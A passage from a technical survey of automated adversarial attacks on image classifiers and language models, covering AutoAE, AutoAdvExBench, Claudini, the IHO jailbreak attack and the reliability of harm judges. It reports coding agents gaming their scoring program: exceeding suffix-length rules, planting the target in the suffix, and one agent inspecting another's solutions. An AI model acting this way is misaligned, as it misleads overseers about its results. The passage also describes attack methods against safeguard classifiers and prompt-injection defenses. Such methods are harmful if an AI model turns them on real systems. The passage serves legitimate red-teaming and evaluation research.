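On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the search never changed the result by more than 0.08 points. AutoAttack already works well on such networks, and the search found only variations of Auto-PGD. The large improvements came on unusual defenses, including several with randomness or a detector. These unusual defenses are also the ones that most need an adaptive attack.

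The two largest improvements depended on a longer search. With the standard time limit, accuracy on k-winners-take-all fell by only 1.35 points, with no sign that a longer search would lower it by a further 46. Yao and colleagues describe their attacks as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack, but this excludes search time. With the search included, their program took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 defenses.

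Yao and colleagues also compared the program with attacks that people had designed. The longer search did better than Stutz and colleagues' own best attack, which had reduced their detector's accuracy to 31.6%. On two other defenses, Tramèr and colleagues' attacks did better, reducing accuracy to 0.16% and 0%, compared with 2.31% and 3.07% for the program. For the first of these defenses, Yao and colleagues had deliberately removed the most effective algorithm from the program, and it found a different attack that worked almost as well. They still leave inventing new techniques to people, because the program can only combine those it is given.

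### AutoAE

AutoAE, the program that Liu and colleagues used on 45 RobustBench defenses, makes fewer choices. It decides only which attacks to include and how many steps each should have. Its pool contains 11 attacks, among them FAB and both kinds of Auto-PGD. Starting with an empty ensemble A, it repeatedly adds the attack a and number of steps t that maximize

[Q(A with a for t steps) − Q(A)] / t

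where Q is the share of pictures that the ensemble breaks. In other words, it chooses the attack that breaks the most additional pictures per step. Liu and colleagues prove that the finished ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many pictures as the best possible ensemble from the same pool with the same number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the network and pictures used in the search.

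Liu and colleagues ran the search on two adversarially trained networks, one for each way of limiting the changes to a picture. These networks ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. The search took about half the computing time of an earlier program for combining attacks. It produced ensembles of four and three attacks, which they applied unchanged to the 45 defenses. AutoAE therefore automates the design of a fixed suite, unlike Yao and colleagues' program, which designs a new attack for each defense.

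On each of the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defenses, accuracy was 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower under AutoAE than under AutoAttack, or at most nine images in 10,000. This suggests that AutoAttack was already close to the limit of what such attacks can achieve on these networks.

AutoAE's pool had no black-box attack such as Square Attack. Without one, an ensemble optimized for networks without gradient masking could fail to detect it in others.

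### Language models as attackers of image defenses

A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them and use the results to decide what to do next. Unlike the earlier search programs, it isn't limited to a list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents can break published image defenses.

AutoAdvExBench started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after several hours of work on each program. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and the benchmark adds 24 simplified ones from a Google course on testing robustness. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, with a limit on how much it can change each picture, and must return altered pictures that fool the defense. A defense counts as broken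 if its accuracy falls below half of its original value.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that runs the defense, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends the attack to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses, or 75%, but only six or nine of the 51 real ones (the paper gives both figures). With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke only 13 of the simplified defenses but 11 of the real ones, or 21%, the best result in the study. Results on the simplified defenses therefore did not predict which model would do better on real ones.

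Most failures had little to do with designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. But when the code did run, no agent managed to work around gradients that pointed in useless directions, the main skill that Athalye and colleagues' attacks required.

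The 21% score doesn't estimate how many defenses are weak, and a score of 100% may be impossible. Carmon and colleagues' network, for example, keeps more than half of its original accuracy under the strongest known attacks, so failing to break it wouldn't be a mistake by the agent. The score could also be too high, because the models' training data may have included published attacks on some of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the attack paper didn't noticeably improve its results.

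These scores date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The attempts also cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so a standard test could include many more of them.

### Claudini

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used newer agents to design attacks on language models. One of the researchers was Andriushchenko, who had broken R2D2 by hand. The agents wrote algorithms that, like GCG, use a model's gradients to search for a suffix, rather than writing jailbreak prompts themselves.

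The agent can use a library of 33 published attacks and a program that scores new ones. In each round, it reads its notes and earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs the scoring program and records what to try next. The score is the loss

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where x is the input, s is the suffix, and t₁ to t_T are the tokens that the attacker wants the model to produce. A low loss means that the model is likely to produce them. Every algorithm gets the same suffix length and the same number of arithmetic operations, so it can't improve its score simply by running longer.

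In one experiment, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks text for harmful content. The attacks were meant to make the model classify requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers as harmless. The best new attack succeeded on 80% of the requests, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

In another experiment, the agents designed algorithms to make small open models produce random sequences of tokens. Panfilov and colleagues then used these algorithms for prompt injection against MetaSecAlign, which was trained to ignore injected instructions. They ran 50 test cases and counted an injection as successful if the model printed a certain word instead of doing what the user had asked. The algorithms computed new suffixes for MetaSecAlign, but the agents had designed the algorithms without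 using that model or any prompt injection task.

The table shows each agent's lowest loss during the search, the same algorithm's loss on new random targets, and the highest attack success rate (ASR) of any of the agent's algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign. The baselines are published attacks. Optuna, an ordinary tuning program, optimized the settings of each one in 100 trials.

| Designer | Loss during search | Loss on new targets | ASR on MetaSecAlign |
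|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 | Not reported |
| Best tuned baseline | 1.70 | 2.45 | 82% |

Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new ideas in the algorithms. The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted their settings. Yao and colleagues' program had done much the same, but people had to divide the methods into parts for it first. Tuning alone had already improved many of the old attacks, so comparing a new attack with untuned ones may exaggerate its advantage.

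The comparison also covers only part of what makes a jailbreak work. To compare the search algorithms fairly, Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the jailbreak-specific features, such as handwritten prompts, that some baselines have. Without its prompt, Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search had an average loss of 12.33, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a poor score here doesn't mean the original attack is weak.

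The algorithms need the model's weights, so nobody can run them directly on a closed model. They also choose tokens instead of text, so if an attacker typed a suffix from the MetaSecAlign experiment as ordinary text, the model might divide it into different tokens and the attack might fail.

### Overfitting and shortcuts

A search can find an algorithm that does well only on the models used to score it. Panfilov and colleagues checked for this with five models, two of which the agents had not used. The table compares the lowest loss from any existing attack, tuned or untuned, with the lowest loss from the Claude attacks they tested.

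| Model | Used in the search | Best existing attack | Best attack by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma 7B | Yes | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 2.01 | 0.40 |

Claude designed its attacks mainly on Qwen, where the improvement was largest. A loss of 0.27 means the model gives each target token a probability of roughly 76%, while 2.24 means about 11%. The improvement was almost as large on Llama 3 8B, so Claude's attacks had not simply overfitted to Qwen. But existing attacks were better on Llama 2 7B, where GCG with tuned settings was best, and on Gemma 2 2B. A standard test that used only Claude's attacks would have overestimated the robustness of these two of the five models. Keeping the old attacks in the ensemble and using worst-case scoring would avoid this.

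Agents can also exploit the scoring program. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude reduced the loss to about 1.19 legitimately. After about 95 versions, it started using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random starting points, and beginning each run with the best suffix from the previous one. The loss fell to 0.028, but the attacks were no more effective on new targets.

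GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the random target, so the agent put the target into the starting suffix. This produced a loss of 0.09 during the search and 0.04 on new random targets, both lower than any result in the table of agents. Testing on new random targets couldn't reveal the problem because the trick worked on them too. But the attack did worse than the best tuned baseline on MetaSecAlign. Panfilov and colleagues excluded the attack from the main comparison and told the agent not to use the trick again.

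Both cases show why an automated search needs a final test that differs from the task used for scoring. Someone also has to read the code the agent writes. Yao and colleagues' program could not have cheated in these ways, because it could only choose from a fixed list of parts.

### Can anyone repeat the search?

Yao and colleagues ran their program three times on the same defenses, and the standard deviation of the measured accuracy was less than 0.2 points. A search by a coding agent is much harder to repeat. In Claudini, the same procedure produced losses on new targets that ranged from 0.24 to 3.64 depending on the agent, even without the shortcut. Two runs by Claude against the safeguard model led to different algorithms. In the random-target experiment, Claude and Kimi arrived at the same algorithm with different settings, but they had started from the same library.

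The runs may not be independent. In another experiment, OpenAI's Codex detected that Claude was using the same chips, looked at Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. Panfilov and colleagues stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. They also fixed the computing budget of each attack, but not the number of tokens an agent could use to design it. A run with GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens. At about 19 minutes per experiment, 100 experiments would take about 32 hours on five A100 chips. Many university groups would have the resources for this, but two groups that both say they "ran Claudini" might have put very different amounts of effort into the search.

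Companies also update and withdraw commercial models, so a researcher may be unable to repeat the search with the same agent a year later. Just as HarmBench has an open judge, a standard search could use an open agent such as Kimi K2.6, which matched Claude on MetaSecAlign. This would keep the results comparable, but over time attackers with newer agents could find stronger attacks than the test does.

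The attacks are easier to reproduce than the search, because Panfilov and colleagues released the algorithms, the baselines and the evaluation code. Anyone can run a published attack, whichever model designed it, and confirm that it breaks a defense. When a search fails, the result depends on the agent, its budget and perhaps luck, and a later model may succeed. A leaderboard could therefore store every successful attack permanently, as RobustBench does with its best known results, but it would have to record the agent and budget whenever a defense survives, and repeat the search from time to time.

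The reported advantage over older attacks has also shrunk, from 44 percentage points to 18. An earlier abstract gave the best baseline's ASR on MetaSecAlign as 56%, while the latest version of the paper gives 82%. The new attacks had an ASR of 100% in both.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that agent-designed attacks should become the minimum test for any new defense, and that a defense that can't survive them isn't credible. The second point is reasonable, since a successful attack disproves a claim of robustness no matter who or what designed it. The first point goes further than their evidence. They tested attacks on only two models built to resist misuse, and the agents designed the MetaSecAlign attacks without studying that defense, so these attacks aren't adaptive in Athalye and colleagues' sense. The safeguard experiment comes closer, because Claude worked against the target itself.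 But neither experiment included a filter around a model, a randomized defense such as SmoothLLM, or a multi-turn conversation. To attack such systems, an agent would have to understand how the defense works and change its approach, which the agents in AutoAdvExBench seldom managed in 2025.

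## Indirect Harm Optimization: a 2026 candidate for a standard jailbreak attack

In June 2026, a group at the Technical University of Munich proposed Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), an attack that needs only the target's answers, whereas the algorithms from Claudini need its weights. In *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that AutoAttack largely gave image researchers a reliable test and that jailbreak researchers still have no equivalent. They offer IHO as a practical step toward one. The group includes Schwinn, who broke circuit breakers with Geisler in 2024.

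Limbach and colleagues have released their code and models, but the paper was still a preprint in August 2026. IHO did much better than older attacks on most of the defended models they tested. The size of its advantage is less certain, because the attack learns from the same judge that scores it.

### Six requirements

Limbach and colleagues list six properties that a standard jailbreak attack should have:

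- Access: the attack should work for someone who can see only the target's answers, since most deployed models are closed.
- Transfer: an attack prepared on one model should work on others, and one prepared on some harmful requests should work on new ones.
- Adaptability: the attack should use the target's responses to adjust itself, even when the target is a model surrounded by filters.
- Applicability: nobody should have to write prompts by hand or build complicated software for each new target. The attack should also need few queries, because a company may notice and block a user who sends thousands.
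- Efficiency: the total cost should be low, including the cost of training any extra models and judging the answers.
- Harmfulness: the attack should keep improving as it gets more computing power, and it should obtain seriously harmful answers instead of ones that barely count.

They argue that no existing attack meets all six. GCG needs the model's weights, for example, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' attacks need a person to adapt the prompts. Nasr and colleagues' attacks are very effective, but other researchers can't run them because the code isn't public.

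Limbach and colleagues also score IHO and four other attacks on each of the six requirements. IHO comes first or ties for first on four, and is second to Nasr and colleagues' attacks on adaptability and harmfulness. Limbach and colleagues admit that the scores depend partly on interpretation. Nasr and colleagues' attacks share the lowest score for transfer, but only because nobody outside that group could test whether they transfer.

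The list leaves out repeatability, although much of the point of AutoAttack was that two groups testing the same defense would get the same result. IHO's training involves random sampling, so two groups could end up with attackers of different strength. Sharing the trained attackers helps only when one of them suits the target.

### Adaptive and adapting attacks

The first version of the paper calls IHO adaptive, using the word loosely for any attack that adjusts itself using signals from the target. Limbach and colleagues justify this by pointing out that hand-designed attacks on particular language model defenses are rare because they take so much work. The second version, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, distinguishes adaptive attacks, which somebody designs for a particular defense, from adapting attacks such as IHO, which adjust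 themselves automatically.

Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack requires full knowledge of the defense, which IHO doesn't use. It learns which prompts get harmful answers but has no information about why the others fail. Because it doesn't need to know how a defense works, everyone can run the same adapting attack on every defense, which makes it suitable as a standard test.

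An adaptive attack can adapt only within the limits of its design. IHO writes short, single messages, so more training will never lead it to split a request across several. A person who knew that a defense checked each message separately might try splitting the request first.

### How the attacker learns

IHO trains a language model with 8 billion parameters to write attack prompts. The attacker writes many prompts for each harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge scores every answer from 0 to 1. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those with high scores and less likely to write prompts like those with low scores. The improved attacker writes a new set, and the process repeats. The aim is to maximize

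(1/|B|) · Σ E[h(b, y)]

where B is the set of harmful requests, y is the target's answer to a prompt written for request b, h is the judge's score, and E is the average over the attacker's prompts and the target's answers. The method is "indirect" because the scores only determine which prompts the attacker learns from. No gradient has to pass through the target or the judge, so the target can include filters that have no usable gradient.

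GCG searches for prompts that make the target begin its answer by agreeing. A model can agree and then write something useless, so GCG may do well by its own measure without getting a harmful answer. IHO instead learns from a score for the whole answer. Earlier research found that most attacks don't become more likely to get a harmful answer as they run. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the scores of IHO's prompts kept rising from cycle to cycle, while GCG's leveled off early.

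This approach depends on a good judge, because the attacker can learn to exploit any consistent mistake it makes. Circuit breakers make this worse, since they cause a model to produce nonsense when asked for harmful content. Limbach and colleagues found that one judge, AEGIS, counted empty answers as successful attacks, and that two versions of Llama Guard gave high scores to the nonsense. They chose StrongREJECT, which scores refusals as zero and other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

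### The comparison with older attacks

Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, six from each of the ten categories, and held out the other 40 for testing. To save money, they trained one attacker per target on all 60 behaviors instead of a separate attacker for each behavior.

The targets were Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and three models trained to resist attacks. One of the three has circuit breakers. The other two were trained to resist disturbances, either to the model's internal values (latent adversarial training) or to the numbers that represent its input (continuous adversarial training). The paper describes all three as versions of Llama 3 8B, but the model it lists for continuous adversarial training is a Llama 2 7B. For two more targets, Limbach and colleagues added PolyGuard, a detector that checks prompts and answers and replaces harmful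 answers with a standard refusal.

In the second version of the paper, nearly every attack had a budget of 512 answers per behavior. There are seven baselines but only six older attacks, because PAIR was tested at both its usual budget and a larger one. AmpleGCG is a model trained to write suffixes like GCG's, Best-of-N makes many random changes to the request, and Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Inpainting uses the same language model as IHO, but without the training. Three of IHO's designers had also worked on Inpainting. While preparing the comparison, the IHO team found a bug in Inpainting's original code and used a corrected version.

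In the main results, an attack succeeds if at least one answer scores above 0.8. On circuit breakers, IHO had an ASR of 62%, while the best baseline had 32%. With the detector added, IHO had 35% and the best baseline 13%. On Qwen 2.5 7B without a detector, one baseline beat IHO by 92% to 87%. In the first version of the paper, which allowed 1,024 answers per behavior, Jailbreak-R1 also beat IHO on Llama 3 8B, by 85% to 77%.

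The next table uses a lower threshold of 0.5 and covers the 60 training behaviors.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, no defense | Circuit breakers | Circuit breakers and detector | Latent adversarial training | Continuous adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 7% | – | 48% | 5% |
| AmpleGCG | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, usual budget | 68% | 25% | 13% | 35% | 45% |
| PAIR, larger budget | 95% | 48% | 38% | 68% | 80% |
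| Best-of-N | 100% | 55% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 100% | 50% | 45% | 85% | 97% |
| Inpainting | 93% | 83% | 70% | 80% | 68% |
| IHO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing with a single attack can be misleading. Best-of-N broke Llama 3 on every behavior but never succeeded against either form of adversarial training, so a researcher who used it alone would have thought both defenses were perfect. Every older attack succeeded less than 70% of the time on at least one of the five models.

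At the lower threshold, IHO's ASR of 100% on every model in the table disproves any claim of complete robustness, but it can't show which defense is best. The higher threshold separates the defenses but makes the result depend more on the judge's exact scores.

At the lower threshold, IHO's attackers also broke all 40 held-out behaviors on seven of the eight targets, and 97% of them on the eighth, Qwen 2.5 7B with the detector, so they hadn't simply memorized prompts for their training behaviors. Limbach and colleagues note that the held-out behaviors were slightly easier, since the baselines also did better on them.

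The held-out behaviors weren't used to choose IHO's settings either, but some of those settings were chosen by testing on circuit breakers and other models that appear in the final comparison. Those tests don't seem to have included models defended by the two kinds of adversarial training, so the results on those models are probably better evidence that the settings suit new defenses.

### Thresholds and number of attempts

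Any threshold can exaggerate small differences. Suppose one attack gets four answers that each score 0.49, and another gets one answer at 0.51 and three at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the first attack has an ASR of 0% and the second 100%, although the first has the higher average score.

The number of attempts also affects ASR. If a judge wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, 512 harmless answers have about a 40% chance of including at least one false success. That chance grows with more attempts, so every attack's ASR eventually approaches 100%.

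Limbach and colleagues developed another measure, expected volume under the surface (EVUS), which averages the success rate over all thresholds and all numbers of attempts up to the limit. If k of the m answers to a request score above a threshold, the chance that n answers drawn at random include at least one of them is

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. For example, if 5 of 512 answers count as harmful, 100 answers drawn at random have a 66% chance of including at least one. EVUS gives the attack with four scores of 0.49 a result of 0.49, and the attack with a single 0.51 a result of 0.32.

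By this measure, IHO scored highest against all eight targets on the training behaviors. It reached 0.79 on circuit breakers, compared with 0.58 for the best baseline, but led by only 0.92 to 0.91 on Qwen 2.5 7B. EVUS was the main measure in the first version of the paper, but the second version moves it to an appendix and returns to ASR. The ASR results are easier to read, but not much easier to compare with those in other papers, which use different judges and thresholds.

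### A commercial model

The language models in these tests date from 2023 or 2024, and none has more than 32 billion parameters. Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a much newer model, through its developer Z.ai's commercial service. They allowed 128 attempts per behavior instead of 512 and counted any request that the service rejected for safety reasons as an empty answer.

IHO's reported ASRs are 85.0% and 92.5%, compared with 22.5% and 27.5% for the baselines. These figures are consistent with the 40 held-out behaviors, which would mean 34 and 37 successes for IHO and 9 and 11 for the baselines. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also larger than the difference on circuit breakers, so IHO's advantage isn't limited to old research models.

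But this is one service, and Limbach and colleagues set the model's reasoning to low. That setting could matter a lot, as it did for Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's tests. Other companies may use stronger filters than Z.ai does.

### Checking the judge

HarmBench and JailbreakBench don't let an attack learn from the judge that will later score it, but in IHO's main results, the attack learns from StrongREJECT, which also scores it. This may give IHO an unfair advantage over baselines that never learned from StrongREJECT's scores.

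To check for this, Limbach and colleagues rescored IHO and Inpainting with HarmBench's judge. In the first version of the paper, IHO's training raised the ASR on circuit breakers from 30% to 80% on the held-out behaviors according to StrongREJECT, but only from 65% to 70% according to HarmBench's judge. The second version gives the HarmBench figures as 50% and 60%. The improvement held up better on some other defenses, such as continuous adversarial training, where the ASR rose from 33% to 62% according to HarmBench's judge.

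Limbach and colleagues conclude that the improvements aren't specific to StrongREJECT. That seems right for most targets, but on circuit breakers the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. The main result there probably overstates how much IHO's training adds, even if the attack does break the defense.

One of the researchers also labeled answers by hand in a blind check. The largest error was for Inpainting on circuit breakers, where StrongREJECT gave an ASR of 36.7% and the human labels gave 11.7%, so the judge overstated the success rate by 213%. On the 60 training behaviors, these figures correspond to 22 apparent successes, of which the researcher confirmed 7. The 36.7% is higher than any baseline's ASR in the main comparison, probably because the check used the larger sample of 1,024 answers per behavior.

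Limbach and colleagues chose StrongREJECT partly because it handled nonsense answers well, yet it was wrong about most of these successes. The 213% error was the worst they found and was for a baseline, so it doesn't show that IHO's own results are that far off. If they were, IHO's 62% on circuit breakers would fall to about 20%, still above Inpainting's corrected figure.

A check by one person can't show how often people would disagree about such answers. The experts who labeled answers for JailbreakBench rarely disagreed, but the half-coherent text that circuit breakers produce may be harder to classify.

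### What the attack costs

Once trained, IHO needs few attempts. Limbach and colleagues compared how many attempts each attack needed to get an answer scoring above 0.8 for 30% of the behaviors. IHO needed 11, GCG 56, Jailbreak-R1 71, Inpainting 252 and PAIR 416. They estimate that writing IHO's 11 prompts takes about a seventieth of the computation Jailbreak-R1 needs for its 71.

These figures leave out IHO's training. The published settings use 15,360 scored answers in each of six cycles, or about 1,500 per training behavior, apparently in addition to the 512 answers in the test. The figure for GCG also leaves out its search, which accounts for most of its computation.

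A fairer comparison would give every attack the same total number of queries to the target, and the baselines might then do better. When the budget doubled from 512 to 1,024 answers, Jailbreak-R1's ASR on circuit breakers rose from 50% to 68% at the lower threshold. However, a trained IHO attacker can work on new requests without further training, so its training is spread over more requests the more it is used.

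### One attacker or several?

Limbach and colleagues also tested each trained attacker on the other targets. The attackers transferred well between models of similar robustness, but did worse when the difference was large. Strongly defended models often refused prompts from attackers trained on weakly defended models, and attackers trained on strongly defended models weren't the best choice against weakly defended ones.

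They therefore recommend an attacker whose training target was about as robust as the new model. But the new model's robustness is hard to know in advance, since the test is meant to measure it. One solution is to train a new attacker for each defense, which takes computing power but no human design. Another is to run several trained attackers and use worst-case scoring. Limbach and colleagues suggest training a single attacker on several targets at once, but leave this to future work.

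AutoAttack contains four attacks because any one of them can fail badly on some network. IHO has shown no such failure so far, but it has been tested against far fewer defenses. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models, while Limbach and colleagues tested IHO against three defenses built in through training, a small version of one detector, and one commercial service. They did not test it against defenses that randomly change the prompt, such as SmoothLLM. Older attacks sometimes beat IHO at the higher threshold, so it would make sense to keep them in the suite, although each additional attack gives the judge more chances to wrongly label a failure as a success.

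*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) also argues for variety, warning that tests with a narrow range of attacks can miss weaknesses that appear only when someone combines several strategies. Its attack, UniAttack, tries several basic attacks, then combines the features that remain effective into one prompt. This makes each prompt more varied, but UniAttack still isn't an ensemble, because a model that refuses a request under the combined prompt might comply under one of the original attacks.

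IHO's comparison also leaves out some recent competing attacks. In *Align to Misalign*, Koo and colleagues (2026) improve the judge's scoring instructions along with the attack prompts, so that the scores better match whether attacks succeed. They report an ASR of 100% on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They tested on AdvBench and JailbreakBench's behaviors, so a direct comparison with IHO should be fairly easy, but the two papers' published figures are not a substitute for one.

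There seems to be no independent replication of IHO yet. The closest work is *ECHO* (2026), an October preprint that also searches for prompts by scoring how harmful the target's answers are. It uses no attacker model. Its scores come from a small judge trained on 29,744 answers from earlier jailbreak attempts, which three larger judges had scored. *ECHO* supports aiming for harmful answers instead of agreeing ones, but it doesn't test IHO's results. Another group could test them with the published code. The result on circuit breakers should come first, with several people labeling the answers.

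## What images offer a standard attack that language models do not

Limbach and colleagues want IHO to do for jailbreak research what AutoAttack did for image research. AutoAttack succeeded partly because Croce and Hein designed it well and partly because image researchers had already agreed on an unusually simple test. Six features of that test, which jailbreak tests only partly share, helped Croce and Hein fix all of AutoAttack's settings in advance.

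| Condition | Image tests with AutoAttack | Jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker's changes | ε, usually 8/255 | Almost any text, though some benchmarks allow only one message |
| Correct label | Comes with the picture | A judge decides |
| Usable gradients | Point toward a wrong answer | On open models only, and usually toward an agreeing first sentence |
| Same input, same answer | RobustBench requires it | Only if the tester turns off random sampling, and not always then |
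| Common budget | Fixed for each attack | Differs between papers |
| Target that stays the same | Stored networks | Open models only |

### A limit on the attacker's changes

In AutoAttack, the limit ε keeps the picture's true class the same and sets the scale of Auto-PGD's steps and Square Attack's color shifts, so one number determines much of the attack. Anyone can check that the attack stayed within ε by subtracting the original picture from the altered one.

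Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr explain in *Position* why jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of the limit on how much an image attack may change a picture. The right answer for a picture depends on the picture, so without a limit an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, which would show nothing. But a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the prompt, so there is no obvious reason to forbid any prompt. Attackers have used role-play, very long messages and random misspellings, and some studies even let them retrain the model.

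However, some harmful answers contain nothing new to the user, such as when the user types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have no common rule for deciding which prompts are valid attacks.

Researchers could impose a limit, for example by allowing only a suffix of a certain length, as Panfilov and colleagues did to compare algorithms. A model that fails such a test would also fail against an attacker who can write anything, and Carlini and colleagues used this argument to defend the limit for images. But passing might mean little, since R2D2 resisted suffix attacks but not attacks in ordinary language.

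### A known correct label

AutoAttack can safely score a model by its worst result on each image because the model's output can be checked against a correct label. A jailbreak test relies on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, so every additional attack or answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT judge in 2024 because early tests often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people check the answers that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful. Schwinn also worked on IHO, which learns from StrongREJECT.

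The researchers used 100 of HarmBench's requests to attack four open models with GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge, PAIR and Best-of-N. They also made the requests directly, many times. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged answers from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant the model had at least partly complied. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and paid others to rate the rest. In a check of 90 ratings, the two groups agreed 95% of the time on whether an answer was harmful.

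Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts match its chart of the ratings.) Many answers in the sample came from Best-of-N, which can try thousands of variations of a request and so gives a judge unusually many chances to err.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the judges' thresholds didn't help. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

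StrongREJECT had already removed the easy cases, so these results don't mean that judges are no better than chance in general. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are refusals. A judge that labels every refusal correctly and guesses on the other 100 is right 95% of the time. But those 100 answers determine the ASR, so a judge can agree closely with people overall and still be almost useless for comparing attacks.

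That probably explains why another 2026 study reports much better judges. Xu, Hu and colleagues published it in May as *SoK*, a common label for security surveys. It is separate from the 2025 survey with the large collection of prompts. They tested judges on JailbreakBench's 300 labeled examples. The best one, which combines the judgments of several language model agents, had an F1 score of 0.99 and an ASR within 0.34 points of the human figure. JailJudge's ASR was off by 8 points, which is far from perfect but doesn't suggest guessing. JailbreakBench's examples were probably easier because they weren't limited to answers that another judge had already flagged.

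Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the measured attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. With a precision of 22%, an ASR of 90% becomes about 20%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it, so an uncorrected leaderboard would have ranked the attacks in the wrong order.

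The correction is rough, because an attack may get several flagged answers to the same request. At 22% precision, one flagged answer gives a 22% chance that the attack really worked, while ten would give 92% if the judge's errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since judges did much worse on some requests than on others. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first, which is still sensible. Adding more judges is less useful, because on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

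They also selected the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. They chose these requests using the same labeled answers they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new answers may be lower. A suite limited to requests that are easy to judge would leave out subtler kinds of harm, such as propaganda.

Prompt injection comes closer to meeting this condition. As Rando and colleagues note, the attacker often wants the agent to take a particular action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the agent did so. A standard attack with worst-case scoring should therefore be easier to build for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

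### Gradients that lead to the goal

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients to search for inputs that produce a wrong answer, which is also what the test counts. GCG instead uses gradients to search for a prompt that makes the model begin with an agreeing sentence. Because GCG can only replace whole tokens, its gradient is much less reliable for predicting which changes will help. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

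Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how much searching for better prompts contributes to an attack. They ran five attacks on four open models with the first 100 HarmBench requests, saved every prompt the attacks tried, sampled many answers to each one, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better prompts than the ones they started with. On two of the models, AutoDAN had little room to improve because its handwritten templates already worked well.

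GCG made refusals rarer, but the answers that weren't refusals didn't become more harmful. The judge-guided version of GCG showed the same pattern, although its loss directly rewards harmful answers. Beyer and colleagues couldn't explain this. The result suggests that a better loss alone may not improve jailbreak attacks the way the DLR loss improved Auto-PGD.

Even the choice between two losses can depend on how many answers are sampled per request. Beyer and colleagues replaced GCG's usual loss, which pushes the model to agree to the request, with one that makes its first token as unpredictable as possible. After 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the new loss had an attack success rate of 29% with one answer per request, compared with 37% for the usual loss. With 50 answers, the new loss was ahead by 84% to 79%. Croce and Hein didn't have to consider this when they compared losses on ordinary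 classifiers, because an ordinary classifier gives the same output every time it is run on the same input.

### The same answer every time

An ordinary image classifier gives the same result each time it sees the same altered picture, so testing the picture once is enough. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. HarmBench and JailbreakBench turn this randomness off, so they miss harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally.

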